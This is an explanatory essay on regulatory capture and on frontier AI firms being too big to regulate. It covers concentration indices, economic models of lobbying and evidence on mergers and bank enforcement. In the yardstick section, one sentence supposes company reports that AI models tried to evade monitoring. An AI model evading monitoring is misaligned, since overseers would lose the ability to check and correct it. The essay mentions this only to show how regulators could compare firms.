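# Regulatory capture and "too big to regulate" in a concentrated AI industry

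## The question and the terms it needs

Only a handful of companies, known as frontier AI companies, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments have begun to write rules for them, and people disagree about whether having so few companies helps or hurts. Two ideas recur in this disagreement. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. "Too big to regulate" describes a firm so large or so needed that the state cannot credibly sanction it, whether or not the firm has influenced policymakers.

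Suppose an agency with 200 inspectors oversees an industry that earns $200 billion a year. If the industry consists of five equal companies, the agency can assign 40 inspectors to each, and each earns $40 billion. If it consists of fifty, the agency can assign four inspectors to each, and each earns $4 billion. People who are relaxed about concentration (the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry) argue that 40 inspectors can learn how one company trains and tests its models, while four probably can't. People who worry about it argue that a company earning $40 billion can hire more lawyers, lobbyists and former officials than one earning $4 billion, and that the government would lose more if the larger company stopped work.

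Going from fifty firms to five multiplies both numbers by ten, so that change alone gives neither side an advantage. The answer depends on things that don't change in proportion to the number of firms, such as how much an inspector must learn afresh for each company, how easily small firms pool their lobbying, and whether customers could replace a company that a regulator had shut down.

### Capture and its two directions

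*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers brought about. People often use "capture" more loosely, for any rule they think a company likes. The stricter definition excludes both a bad law that legislators wrote without any company's involvement and a good law that a company lobbied for. Some contact between companies and regulators is even desirable on this view, since the companies have technical knowledge that the regulators need.

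The first part is hard to apply because it requires deciding what the public interest is, and the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named fourteen different goals for AI regulation. A licensing rule that slows down new companies could look like capture to someone who cares most about innovation and like success to someone who cares most about preventing harm. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that stand to gain from making them.

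Capture can make rules stricter or looser. In the classic account, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established firms want strict rules. A licence requirement is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost that new firms must meet and established firms have already met. It lets the established firms earn a rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow. An AI company could gain this advantage by persuading legislators to write its existing safety practices into law. It would then pay almost nothing to comply, while its competitors would pay to catch up.

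Later work added the opposite case, in which industry obtains weak rules, an exemption, no rules at all, or strict rules that nobody enforces. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (von Thun, 2023), an essay from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, covers both cases. Von Thun expected large AI companies to persuade policymakers to weaken rules, and also thought that rules which ignored market power could drive smaller companies out of business. Since captured rules can be strict or weak, identifying capture requires knowing who wanted the rule, what they did to get it, and who was worse off afterwards.

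### Two failures that are not capture

Oversight can also fail when no company has influenced anybody, but influence is plain in the case of the AI startup Mistral. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the company and then, as Wei and colleagues recount, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. Whether this counts as capture depends on what the lobbying achieved and whether it harmed the public, but the case shows that a company doesn't have to be very large to have a well-connected advocate.

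The racially targeted housing advertisements that Facebook made possible illustrate a failure of regulatory capacity. An expert at a technology foundation told Wei and colleagues that companies had broken old rules online, sometimes for ten years, because the enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to apply those rules to the technology industry. The underlying problem is information asymmetry, the gap between what a firm knows about its product and what its regulator knows, which can exist without any lobbying. The line between this and capture blurs when a company deliberately withholds information to keep its regulator ignorant, because the company is then partly responsible for the ignorance.

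Dependence is different again. Von Thun warned that critical industries and government services increasingly rely on cloud computing and AI, which exposes them to single points of failure. The warning concerned server outages, cyberattacks and faulty algorithms, but the same reliance would weaken a regulator's threats. Imagine a tax office that runs on one company's models. An order to switch those models off would also stop the tax office, and an honest, expert regulator might well decide not to give it. (This is close to, but not the same as, being "too big to fail", which describes a firm whose collapse would do so much harm that a government is expected to rescue it.)

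The three failures need different remedies. Limits on gifts and on the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates) address influence. They don't supply an agency with the engineers it lacks, and hiring engineers doesn't help a tax office that has only one supplier. Concentration probably also affects the three differently. Having fewer firms should make each one easier for an agency to know but harder to do without. The effect of concentration on influence is much less obvious.

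### How concentrated frontier AI is

The five companies in the opening example have real counterparts. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates how much computing power ("compute") the largest US developers use, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. Still, the largest of the five probably had less than three times the compute of the smallest, so they are rough peers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the list does not yet cover Chinese developers, partly because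 the group knows the US industry better.

Counting by ownership gives a different group of five companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only Google and Meta belong to both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

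Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000, and fifty score 200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, so an industry of five equal AI companies would qualify.

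The score depends on what the shares measure. Akimitsu gets about 490 by counting the frontier models that each developer released in 2025, and 1,149 by measuring use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers want to choose among models, so its traffic is probably more spread out than the market as a whole. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between organisations and gets an even lower figure, but notes that weighting by revenue would likely raise it.

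Measures of consumer use point the other way. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time this year (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The analytics firm Sensor Tower put the shares at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude (Monavista Daily, 2026, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*). But ChatGPT's users open it far more often. Graphite estimated that it had more than 81% of all sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*).

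Among businesses that build on the companies' models, OpenAI ranks second to Anthropic, according to an estimate by the investor Menlo Ventures. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses this estimate, which gives Anthropic 32% of this use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, but warns that such surveys draw on different samples and measure different things.

The table puts these on one scale. Where a source gives only shares, the index is the sum of the squares of the shares listed, so the true value is somewhat higher.

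| What the measure counts | Index | Equal-sized firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships, model layer | 360 | 28 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 | Akimitsu |
| Business use of models | at least 2,049 | under 5 | *The Inference Bottleneck* |
| Chatbot users, mid-2026 | at least 3,026 | about 3 | Monavista Daily |
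| Chatbot sessions, September 2026 | at least 6,561 | about 1.5 | EconoTimes |

Anyone who wants to call the industry fragmented, or a near-monopoly, can find a row that agrees.

The trend in AI market concentration is clearer than the level. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described a 2023 market in which one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a significant technological lead. It reproduced figures giving OpenAI and its partner Microsoft a combined 69% of the generative AI market at the end of that year, and Google 7%. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, though OpenAI still led clearly in users and revenue.

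Concentration has continued to fall since then. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for paid access to language models at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period. The paper labels the latest figure "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the older threshold of 2,500, but the market is still highly concentrated under the current one.

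Over the same years the companies' revenue grew enormously, which an index of market shares does not measure. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the entire generative AI market in 2023. By August 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

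Anthropic's quarterly sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal) and reached $17 billion in the third (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because its figures include the full value of sales through cloud companies. Either company could spend more on lobbying than the whole industry did in 2023, though neither has the market share that OpenAI had that year.

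Changes at the top of the AI industry matter less for oversight than for the question of permanent monopoly, because the regulator still faces the same two companies when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI. Some observers take these changes as proof that concentration is nothing to worry about. A study by CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, stresses that market leaders keep getting overtaken, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued earlier that a first mover's lead in AI tends to attract competitors. Both arguments are a good reply to fears of permanent monopoly.

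The decline in concentration may not last. Korinek and Vipra found economies of scale in compute, data and talent that could push the market back towards concentration. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and says it depends on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, would replace the single index with a set of indicators, including how easily customers can switch and how easily new firms can obtain key inputs.

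For regulation, too, it makes sense to use several measures and match each to a problem. Compute and capability indicate how many companies an agency's inspectors must understand. Revenue indicates what a company could spend on influence. Dependence is mainly about use by governments and critical services, which none of the figures above shows separately.

### The limit of counting US companies

The AI industry extends beyond a few American companies. Every leading model on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country were about four months behind the best closed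 ones in the first part of 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities was wider, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup MoonshotAI announced in July 2026, entered one independent ranking in third place. Chinese open-weight models also drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter that month, though Akimitsu cautions that one platform does not capture all usage. A US agency that supervised all five large American developers perfectly would therefore know the most capable models well but have little control over models perhaps half a year behind them.

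### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Little of the evidence on whether an industry with few firms is easier or harder to regulate comes from AI. When Wei and colleagues did their interviews in early 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from older industries, and it is uneven.

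Formal models can show which assumptions make a small number of firms easier or harder to control, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI. Statistical studies can follow thousands of firms and compare their lobbying or size with the penalties that regulators impose. However, firms that lobby heavily differ from other firms in many ways, and those differences may explain a correlation. Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning inspectors or the way inspectors are paid, but they test narrow changes in settings very different from an AI laboratory.

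Unlike these methods, investigations of Boeing and the big banks can draw on internal emails and testimony under oath, which can show how a particular official reached a decision. But investigators look at cases where something has already gone wrong, so their reports are little help in estimating how often large firms escape control. Interviews and document studies come closest to showing how AI policy is made in practice. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public and influence is hard to measure in numbers. However, an expert's beliefs about influence do not prove that it changed a law.

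The public record of lobbying reports, election spending, bills and enforcement actions (a regulator's formal orders and penalties) is the most current source, and anyone can check it. It can show that a company spent money against a bill and that the bill then failed. But the second part of the definition of capture requires evidence that the bill would have passed without that spending, which the record can rarely provide.

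## What formal models predict when an industry has few firms

### Stigler's conjecture and Peltzman's correction

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because large groups suffer more from free riding. A favourable rule benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose a rule would bring an industry $100 million and the campaign for it would cost $15 million. If five firms share the gain equally, each gets $20 million and would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. With fifty firms, each gets only $2 million, so the campaign won't happen unless at least eight agree to split the cost. Customers are even harder to organise. If the rule costs ten million people $12 each, they lose $120 million in total, but hardly anyone will spend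 a week opposing it to save $12.

Stigler drew on Olson for the idea that compact groups of producers are better at solving this problem, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He argued that they usually prefer barriers to entry over cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well.

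Stigler was cautious about how the number of firms affects an industry's political influence. Economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and Stigler offered only a "plausible" conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. He also noted that politics can favour small firms. When the US government divided up the oil quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article, but that criticism is about his general thesis on who benefits from regulation.

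In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman corrected that thesis by accounting for consumers. In his model, a politician loses consumers' support as prices rise and gains the industry's support as profits rise, and so settles on a price between the competitive and monopoly levels. Regulation therefore raises prices in an industry of many small firms, where they would otherwise be near the competitive level, and lowers them in a near-monopoly. On this reasoning, customers of a concentrated industry have the most to gain from a regulator, even one motivated entirely by politics.

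### What protection is worth to ten firms, two or one

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) models the conjecture about concentration in two stages. Firms first lobby a regulator, then compete in the market that the regulator's decision has shaped.

Customers pay a price P = A + R − Q, where Q is the industry's total output, A is the size of the market, and R is the protection the regulator grants, such as a tariff or a licensing rule that hinders outsiders. Raising R by one raises the price customers will pay for the same quantity by one. Each unit costs 1 to make. Each firm chooses its output while taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With n identical firms, each earns a profit of (A + R − 1)²/(n + 1)².

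When there is no protection, a small increase in R is therefore worth 2n(A − 1)/(n + 1)² per unit to the whole industry and 2(A − 1)/(n + 1)² to a single firm.

In the lobbying stage, the regulator values what the firms offer, such as campaign contributions, useful information or bribes. But the regulator also cares about the public, for whom the best policy is R = 0, and counts any departure from it as a loss of wR²/2, where w measures how much the regulator minds. The outcome is the R that maximises the industry's profit minus this loss, and the firms together give exactly enough to compensate the regulator.

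The table uses invented values, A − 1 = 10 and w = 2, so only the pattern matters.

| Number of firms | Value of protection to the industry, per unit of R | Value to one firm, per unit of R | Protection granted (R) | Total lobbying payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 2.86 | 8.16 |
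| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 11.11 |

Protection is worth about thirty times as much to a monopolist as to one firm among ten (5 against 0.17). A factor of ten comes from Olson's free-rider problem, since nine tenths of the industry's gain goes to the other firms. The remaining factor of three comes from competition. When protection increases, all ten firms produce more, which pushes the price most of the way back down. One unit of protection raises the price by only 0.09 with ten firms, compared with 0.50 for a monopolist. So ten firms that cooperated perfectly in their lobbying but still competed for customers would have less to gain from protection than a monopolist.

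In the main version of the model, the regulator in effect coordinates the firms, so there is no free riding and competition alone explains the differences in total payments. Cowgill and colleagues introduce free riding by adding a set-up cost, such as the cost of hiring a firm's first lobbyists. With the same numbers and two firms, before the set-up cost, each firm earns 11.1 if neither lobbies and 14.3 if both do. If only one lobbies, it earns 12.5 and its rival earns 14.1. The first firm would pay up to about 1.4 to start lobbying, but the second would pay only up to 0.2. A monopolist would pay up to 8.3 to start lobbying.

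None of this requires the firms to get richer or bigger, so it is a separate concern from a $40 billion company being able to afford more lobbyists. Two firms that merge have about the same combined revenue as before, but they stop competing away the benefit of a favourable rule. Cowgill and colleagues' merger data are consistent with their model, although Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* concludes that neither is robust enough for antitrust enforcers to quantify the link.

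Payments also grow with market size. They rise with the square of A − 1, so doubling A − 1 quadruples them. If the industry goes from two firms to five while A − 1 doubles, total payments rise from 8.2 to 10.4, despite the large fall in concentration. The AI market has changed in roughly this way since 2023, becoming less concentrated and much larger. In this model, a falling concentration index is therefore weak evidence that lobbying is falling.

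### A lead that politics first extends and then freezes

In Cowgill and colleagues' model, firms lobby once. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models repeated rounds, in which the rule set in one round affects the market in the next. There are two firms, a leader with better technology and a follower. In each round, the leader decides whether to pay for a further improvement. A policymaker who cares only about personal reward then decides whether to impose a minimum technology standard that only the leader can meet. With the standard in force, the follower can't sell anything, and the leader earns a monopoly profit and gives the policymaker a fixed share of the extra profit. Without the standard, both firms sell and the follower catches up by one step.

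A small initial lead, which may be pure luck, is enough to start a feedback loop. The leader's market power gives it political power, which makes the standard possible. The standard stops the follower from catching up, so the leader pulls further ahead and gains more market power.

The loop has a limit because a leader far enough ahead needs little protection. Suppose the leader would earn 100 as a monopolist and 60 in competition. Protection is then worth 40, and a policymaker who takes a quarter of that gets 10. One more improvement would raise the monopoly profit to 105 and the competitive profit to 85. Competitive profit rises more because lower costs also let the leader take customers from its rival. Protection would then be worth only 20, and the policymaker would get 5. A patient policymaker would rather suspend the standard for a round, let the follower catch up, and then collect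 10 again. Callander and colleagues call this managed competition.

The leader expects to lose its protection if it improves its technology. If it doesn't improve, it keeps its protection and earns 90 after paying the policymaker. If it makes an improvement that costs 4 and loses its protection, it earns only 81. So it stops improving, even though a monopolist with guaranteed protection would have made the improvement and earned 96. The market ends up with a single protected seller whose technology no longer advances, often at a lower level than a permanently protected monopolist would have reached. The policymaker never has to carry out the threat to withdraw protection. Stagnation can start earlier when the policymaker is more secure in office, because a patient official puts more weight on future payments.

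The firms in this basic version look only one round ahead. Firms that plan further ahead sometimes keep investing during a period of competition, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

Callander and colleagues offer the US telephone company AT&T as a historical parallel. A 1913 settlement with the government ended up protecting its regional monopolies, and by the 1970s its network had fallen well behind what was technically possible. Mobile phones were ready in the early 1970s, but the regulator approved them only in 1983 and then required two providers in each area, although AT&T had wanted to be the only one. The parallel is suggestive at best, as Callander and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can observe how much AT&T would have invested under permanent protection.

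In one variation on the model, the follower leaves the market for good if it is shut out for long enough. The policymaker therefore has to let it compete now and then to keep it in the market, and the leader keeps improving during those spells. The follower eventually leaves anyway, and the leader then has advanced technology, no competitor, no protection and no reason to pay anybody. Someone who measured political power by lobbying budgets would see a firm that hardly lobbied and had earned its position, and would miss the political protection that helped it along the way.

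Politicians may also like concentration even when no one lobbies them. In *Antitrust and corporate taxation*, Pond and Lee (2025) point out that large profits can supply both tax revenue and rewards for business-friendly politicians, and they expect competition policy to be more lenient towards firms that bring in more tax revenue. A government that is lenient towards a company to protect this revenue depends on the company, even if no one has captured the government.

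### What the regulator doesn't know

These models assume that regulators fully understand the industry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole drop that assumption in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), in which a legislature sets the terms, an agency inspects the firm, and the firm knows more about its own costs than either of them.

If a firm can provide a service for either 80 or 100 and legislators can't tell which, they must offer 100 to be sure of getting the service. A firm with costs of 80 then keeps a rent of 20. An inspector who discovered the true cost could save taxpayers that 20. The legislators' ignorance therefore gives the firm a reason to lobby, and it would pay up to 20, perhaps in the form of a future job, for the inspector's silence.

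The legislature can protect against capture by making the firm's secret worth less. If it reimburses the firm's measured costs and lets the firm keep only a quarter of any saving, the secret is worth 5 instead of 20. But the firm then has much less reason to cut its costs, which makes the industry less efficient.

Laffont and Tirole also find that an industry has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature ignorant than when it gains from informing it, because an inspector can hide a finding but can't easily invent one. For the same reason, an earlier summary of *The politics of government decision-making* rejects the simple view that regulation goes to whichever group will pay most for it. The model concerns production costs, but the argument should also apply to an unfavourable safety test result that only the company has seen, if publishing it would cost the company money.

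A regulator that doesn't know what a service ought to cost can compare firms. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that the regulator set the price each firm receives according to the costs of other, identical firms. If the other firms spend 90 on average, this one receives 90 whatever it spends, so it keeps whatever it saves. In Shleifer's model, each firm then cuts costs by the socially efficient amount. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses something similar when it pays hospitals according to a patient's diagnosis.

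Under yardstick competition, a regulator pays each firm according to other firms' costs. A monopolist has no other firm to be compared with, and when there are two firms, each is compared only with its rival. If both keep their costs at 100 when they could manage 80, both receive 100. In *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, Chong and Huet (2006) model this case with two identical firms that interact repeatedly. They find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. More firms also make the average steadier. A firm with unusual costs shifts the average by a quarter of its deviation when there are four firms, and by a forty-ninth when there are 49.

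The firms must be comparable as well as numerous. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences the regulator observes, but Bisceglia, Cellini and Grilli, in *On the dynamic optimality of yardstick regulation*, find that the scheme is fully efficient from the start only if the firms begin alike and stick to plans made in advance. If the firms keep adjusting to one another, it never becomes fully efficient. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, adds that comparison may discourage useful investment and that a regulator may do better with less information. A firm has little reason to make a costly improvement if the regulator will use the results against it.

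For AI, a rough comparison between companies is probably more realistic than a pricing formula. If four companies report that their models tried to evade monitoring and a fifth reports nothing, an agency knows to look at the fifth first. A merger or two would make this check much weaker. It also requires the companies to run similar tests, and it would miss a problem that they all stayed silent about.

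### When fewer firms help the government

The case for a small number of firms starts with the staff time a regulator needs to understand each one. Take the agency with 200 inspectors again, and suppose that learning how a company's systems work occupies three inspectors for a year, whatever the company's size. Fifty companies would take up 150 inspectors and leave 50 for actual inspection, while five companies would take up 15 and leave 185.

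The advantage disappears, however, if the time inspectors need to learn about a company grows in proportion to its size. Each of the five companies is ten times as large as each of the fifty, so it would need thirty inspectors, and the total would be 150 either way. Concentration makes inspection easier to the extent that a large company's operations are repetitive, for instance because it uses one training process for many products. How the number of inspectors needed grows with company size is an empirical question.

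*Competition and Political Power*, a preliminary paper by Ducci and Miller, reverses the usual account of capture by examining how politicians control firms. It compares a city with three taxi companies of a thousand cabs each to a city with three thousand owner-drivers. Politicians want things such as campaign signs and donations from taxi firms, and can have the police harass those that refuse. Pressuring the head of a thousand-cab company takes more effort than pressuring one driver, but far less than a thousand times as much. If the effort grew with the square root of the fleet size, for example, controlling the three companies would take about 95 units of effort, compared with 3,000 for the three thousand drivers.

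Small firms can lobby together through a trade association, which gives three thousand drivers the same lobbying strength as three companies. Politicians still have to pressure the members one at a time, so concentration makes firms easier for politicians to control without much changing the firms' own influence. Ducci and Miller regard this as a danger to democracy, and warn that giving antitrust agencies more power over large firms could make it worse. But an honest regulator who wants a safety problem fixed would also find it easier to pressure three chief executives than three thousand drivers.

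How much this contradicts Cowgill and colleagues depends on whether firms contribute to their trade association. Ducci and Miller assume that firms can pool their strength at no cost, which rules out Olson's free riders. If half the drivers don't pay their dues, the three large companies regain their advantage. Ducci and Miller also hold market power fixed and change the size of the firms, while Cowgill and colleagues' result comes from weaker competition. Both could be right about the same industry, in which case a few large AI companies would have more to gain from lobbying and also be easier for a government to pressure.

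### What the predictions depend on

Cowgill and colleagues' result holds only if firms want the same thing. When a market leader lobbies for a rule and a challenger lobbies against it, each spends partly to offset the other, so a merger between them could reduce total lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues covered this case in an earlier version of their paper and accept that theory alone can't determine whether mergers increase or reduce lobbying. An industry of five companies that disagree about regulation might therefore lobby heavily and still achieve little.

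In the model, the best policy is no protection, so everything the firms obtain is a loss to everybody else. Safety rules differ because they can also benefit the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that rules with real benefits can still hurt competition. Large drug companies cope with the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and the bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. An AI testing requirement could likewise protect both the public and the established companies.

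The same algebra applies to companies that want weaker rules. A rule that adds 1 to every firm's cost per unit has the same effect on profits as setting R to −1. A monopolist's extra incentive to fight a shared burden is therefore as large as its extra incentive to seek a shared favour. The model gives no reason to expect strict capture rather than lax capture. The direction depends on whether a rule falls mainly on the companies themselves or on their would-be competitors.

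Callander and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion depends on the policymaker's motives. A policymaker who cares about public welfare but can't make binding promises never protects the leading firm, so ordinary competition follows. One who can make binding promises does even better by rewarding investment with temporary protection, much as a patent does. But if the policymaker is selfish, binding promises make the outcome worse, because the threat to withdraw protection then works from the first improvement.

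All these models leave out what the state would lose by punishing a firm. In them, a regulator who refuses a lobbyist loses only a payment. Ducci and Miller note that a firm with market power can threaten to withhold its service, but their taxi model doesn't include that threat. In Cowgill and colleagues' market, closing a firm reduces output more when there are fewer firms. If a regulator closes one of five equal firms and the other four expand to their new equilibrium, total output falls by only 4%. Closing one of two cuts it by 25%, and closing a monopolist removes all of it. Even the 4% figure assumes that the remaining firms can expand quickly, which for AI companies requires spare chips and electricity.

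## Statistical studies of lobbying, enforcement and inspection

### Lobbying after a merger

A merger suddenly reduces the number of firms in an industry, which makes it a useful test of whether concentration leads to more lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues tested their model's prediction on mergers among US listed companies from 1999 to 2017. They matched each company to its federal lobbying reports and to the spending of its political action committee (PAC), through which a US company makes campaign contributions.

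Cowgill and colleagues treat companies that later merge as a single unit both before and after the merger, because a merged company will usually spend more on lobbying than either of its parts did. If a buyer spent $300,000 and its target spent $200,000 before the merger, only spending above $500,000 afterward counts as an increase.

The harder problem is that companies choose when to merge. A company with big plans might buy a rival and hire lobbyists in the same year without one causing the other. Cowgill and colleagues address this first with a panel event study, which follows each unit before and after its merger and controls for fixed or slowly changing characteristics. This works if the remaining differences in timing are unrelated to what the company could gain from lobbying. They also use a differential exposure design, based on merger waves across the whole economy. As the waves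 rise and fall, they compare lobbying by companies whose characteristics make them more likely to merge during a wave with lobbying by less exposed companies. No single company decides when a national wave arrives, so its private plans affect this comparison less.

Across the two designs, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, or about 15% to 35% of what merging firms normally spend. (Cowgill and colleagues call these figures annual in a summary for a Harvard law forum, but the paper's figures are per half-year, so the yearly increase is $140,000 to $360,000.) At the beginning of the period, 8% of the firms lobbied, and the average merger raised the chance of setting up a first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Once a company had such a team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. Campaign contributions also rose,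 by $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, but that result is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

The increases were larger when the merging companies belonged to the same industry, as the model predicts. Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. If companies lobbied to get their mergers approved, spending should have risen beforehand, but there was little sign that it did. If merged companies lobbied because politicians had started attacking them, their managers should have discussed political risk with investors more often, but they didn't.

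### Lobbying across whole industries

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, reached a much less worrying conclusion from nearly a million lobbying records covering the same years. They found no significant positive correlation between how concentrated an industry's sales are and how concentrated its lobbying is, and in some versions of the analysis the correlation was significantly negative. Concentrated industries also didn't spend the larger share of revenue on lobbying that Olson's argument about free riders would predict. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 firms with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that spent most on lobbying.

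Cowgill and colleagues found that total lobbying rises after a merger, although the relationship between revenue and lobbying implies that it should fall. When a firm's revenue grew by 10%, its lobbying grew by less than 10%, and this was about as true of the top firms in a sector as of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that lobbying grows with the square root of revenue, and that two equal firms each spend $1 million. After merging, they would have twice the revenue of either firm and would spend $1.41 million, down from $2 million.

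The studies probably conflict partly because they compare different things. Industries differ in how much they need from government, and one that sells weapons or medicines to the state will lobby heavily however many firms it has. McCarty and Shahshahani call their work mainly descriptive, and comparisons between industries can't easily remove such differences. Cowgill and colleagues compare the same companies before and after a change, which is better evidence on what a merger does. The two studies also measure different things. If all five firms in an industry double their lobbying, the industry lobbies twice as much but its lobbying is no more concentrated.

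A third source, the American Economic Liberties Project's *ICYMI*, reports that lobbying rose in the years after internet companies, drug makers, and oil and gas firms consolidated. The group campaigns against monopolies, and three industries are too few to establish whether consolidation increases lobbying.

So a merger between two leading AI companies would probably lead to more lobbying by the combined company, but there is little support for the idea that a few firms generally do most of the lobbying in concentrated industries. Neither study measures what the money achieved. McCarty and Shahshahani also point out that firms can gain political power in other ways, including what political scientists call structural power, which comes from policymakers' dependence on business investment and jobs. A company with structural power may not need to lobby much.

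### Banks that lobby receive fewer penalties

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) covers all US commercial and savings banks during the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, when regulators issued many penalties. It counts severe formal enforcement actions by the three federal bank regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to take such action against banks that lobbied. If 10 in every 100 banks that didn't lobby received a penalty, five or six in every 100 comparable banks that lobbied would. Each additional year of lobbying experience reduced the probability by a further 11.4%, according to Lambert's summary for the Cato Institute.

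Simply comparing banks that lobby with banks that don't could mislead in either direction. Banks that expect trouble have more reason to lobby, which would hide a real effect of lobbying. Well-run banks may be more likely both to lobby and to have a clean record, which would make lobbying seem to reduce penalties even if it didn't. Lambert therefore uses instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects whether a bank lobbies but has no other connection to whether the regulator penalises it. Suppose, for example, that a new direct flight to Washington made lobbying cheaper for the banks in one city without making their loans any safer. If regulators then penalised those banks less often, lobbying would be the likely reason. Lambert's result holds up under this method. The weak point of any such study is the assumption that the instrument has no other connection to the outcome,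 which data alone can't prove.

If lobbying does reduce penalties, it may do so by informing regulators rather than capturing them. Banks know more about their own loans than regulators do, and a lobbyist may explain why an apparent violation is harmless. An official who then drops the case has made a better decision. Banks that lobby would receive fewer penalties under either explanation, so the 44.7% figure can't be used to tell them apart.

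Lambert compared the performance of banks that lobbied with that of other banks to test whether capture or useful information better explained the effects of lobbying. The banks that lobbied had a 12% higher risk of default and an almost 50% lower return on assets. They had also expanded more aggressively before the crisis and ended up with bad loans after it. If lobbying mainly conveyed good news, these banks should have outperformed the others. Lambert therefore concludes that capture fits the evidence better, but concedes that useful information may also play some part.

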